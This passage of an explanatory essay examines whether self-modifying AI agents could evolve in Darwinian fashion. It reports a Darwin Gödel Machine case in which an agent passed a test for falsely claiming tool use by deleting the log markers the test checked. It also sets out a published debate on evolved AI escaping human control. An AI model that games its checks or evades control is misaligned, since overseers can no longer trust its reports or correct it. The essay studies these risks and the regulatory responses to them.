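| Search with ten variants | 3.9 |

Most of the advantage of search over learning is already present with a single variant, when the evaluator has nothing to choose from. This advantage comes from assuming that every variant moves in the right direction, by a quarter of the gap on average. The model has no mutation or harmful variants, so we can't tell from it whether search would still be faster if most variants were harmful.

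Learning doesn't always work better than selection alone in the long run either, because it makes the lineages more alike and leaves selection less to act on. In this example, if individuals closed less than 7.8% of the gap per generation, the loss would eventually shrink more slowly than under selection alone.

### Faster progress towards a wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent approaches that target as quickly as it would approach the right one, and more variants make it faster. The agent therefore appears to be improving when measured by that evaluator.

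Suppose the best value is 0.6 but the evaluator's target is 0.5. The formula for lost growth gives a loss of 0.081 per generation at the starting value of 0.4 and 0.020 at 0.5, so the lineage recovers three quarters of the loss but never the rest. If the target is 0.9 instead, the loss rises to 0.31, nearly four times the loss at the starting value.

Selection can eventually correct the population, because it depends on how many offspring individuals actually have and not on the evaluator, but only if some lineage has the right behaviour. Even then, it may take a long time. With a target of 0.5, that lineage grows only slightly faster than the others. If it starts with one individual in 10,000, it needs roughly 450 generations to match them in number.

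Lo and Zhao describe a test in the Darwin Gödel Machine that looked for agents that report using tools they hadn't used. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the log markers the test relied on. A loophole like this leads a lineage steadily in the wrong direction, whereas a test that accepts harmful changes at random slows the lineage down or makes it decline haphazardly. Running the test more often doesn't correct the error, because the loophole produces the same wrong result each time.

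### The warning about evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that current trends may soon produce AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution, and that debates on AI safety have underrated this possibility. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

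Müller and colleagues don't think breeding AI guarantees control over it. Breeding cattle for milk has little effect on how easy they are to manage, but people will probably select AI for greater cognitive ability, which narrows the gap in ability that lets people stay in charge. They also expect that once such systems evolve in the open, imperfect attempts at control will favour the variants that escape them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

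The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that AI is still thoroughly domesticated. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, people chose the benchmarks that determine which agents have offspring. He compares even selection by thousands of users with different purposes to dog breeding, not to life in the wild. He adds that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. However, he agrees that blind evolution in the open would be dangerous, and he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves.

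Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Arithmetic supports this point, since an agent that fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test tasks without such a failure. They also argue that regulators shouldn't wait for scientific certainty when the possible harm includes the collapse of society.

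Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, points out that breeders selected dogs by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He also objects that a rule of acting before there is certainty leaves out the benefits people lose by blocking a technology, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example.

The two sides mostly disagree about how close uncontrolled evolution is, and none of the experiments on small models can settle that. Hintze's fast mutant shows that selecting by a breeder's own criterion can ruin a population within 18 generations. But a population that dies out poses no threat, and the mutational meltdowns show that replication with heritable variation doesn't by itself lead to ever more capable descendants.

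Rana and Singh want regulators to check for autonomous replication, lasting inheritance, a source of variation, selection pressure, and access to outside systems, instead of relying on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems. They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tool libraries and adapters. A developer could then find the generation in which a harmful change first appeared and return to the version before it.

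### The case that exact copying limits evolution

Hintze observes that most mutations with any effect do harm. A replicator that copies itself more accurately therefore has more working offspring, so selection lowers the mutation rate. In living things, chance and the resources needed for accurate copying keep the rate above zero, but in software it can fall to zero. It did so in the twelve frozen populations, which could then no longer adapt. Hintze concludes that Darwinian evolution in such replicators may end itself.

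Agents on fixed weights copy their files exactly from the start, so their variation must come from edits made between copies. Selection could suppress these edits as well. A line in AGENTS.md that forbids any change to the agent's files would have much the same effect as the two characters that switched off mutation in Hintze's models.

Whether such a lineage would spread depends on the average effect of its edits. If the agent's test is so poor that 69% of the accepted changes that have any effect are harmful, and the gains are no larger than the losses, agents that never edit their files will outlast those that do. If a better test cuts the harmful share to 12%, agents that keep editing should outlast those that don't. Exact copying limits evolution through copying errors but doesn't rule out improvement through inherited learning. Hintze allows for this, and suggests the name "Lamarckian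 self-modification" for models that copy their weights and then fine-tune the copy.

A lineage that has stopped editing its files also can't adjust when its surroundings change. If a supplier switches to a different date format, every copy will keep misreading the invoices, while agents that still update their notes can correct the mistake and pass the correction on.
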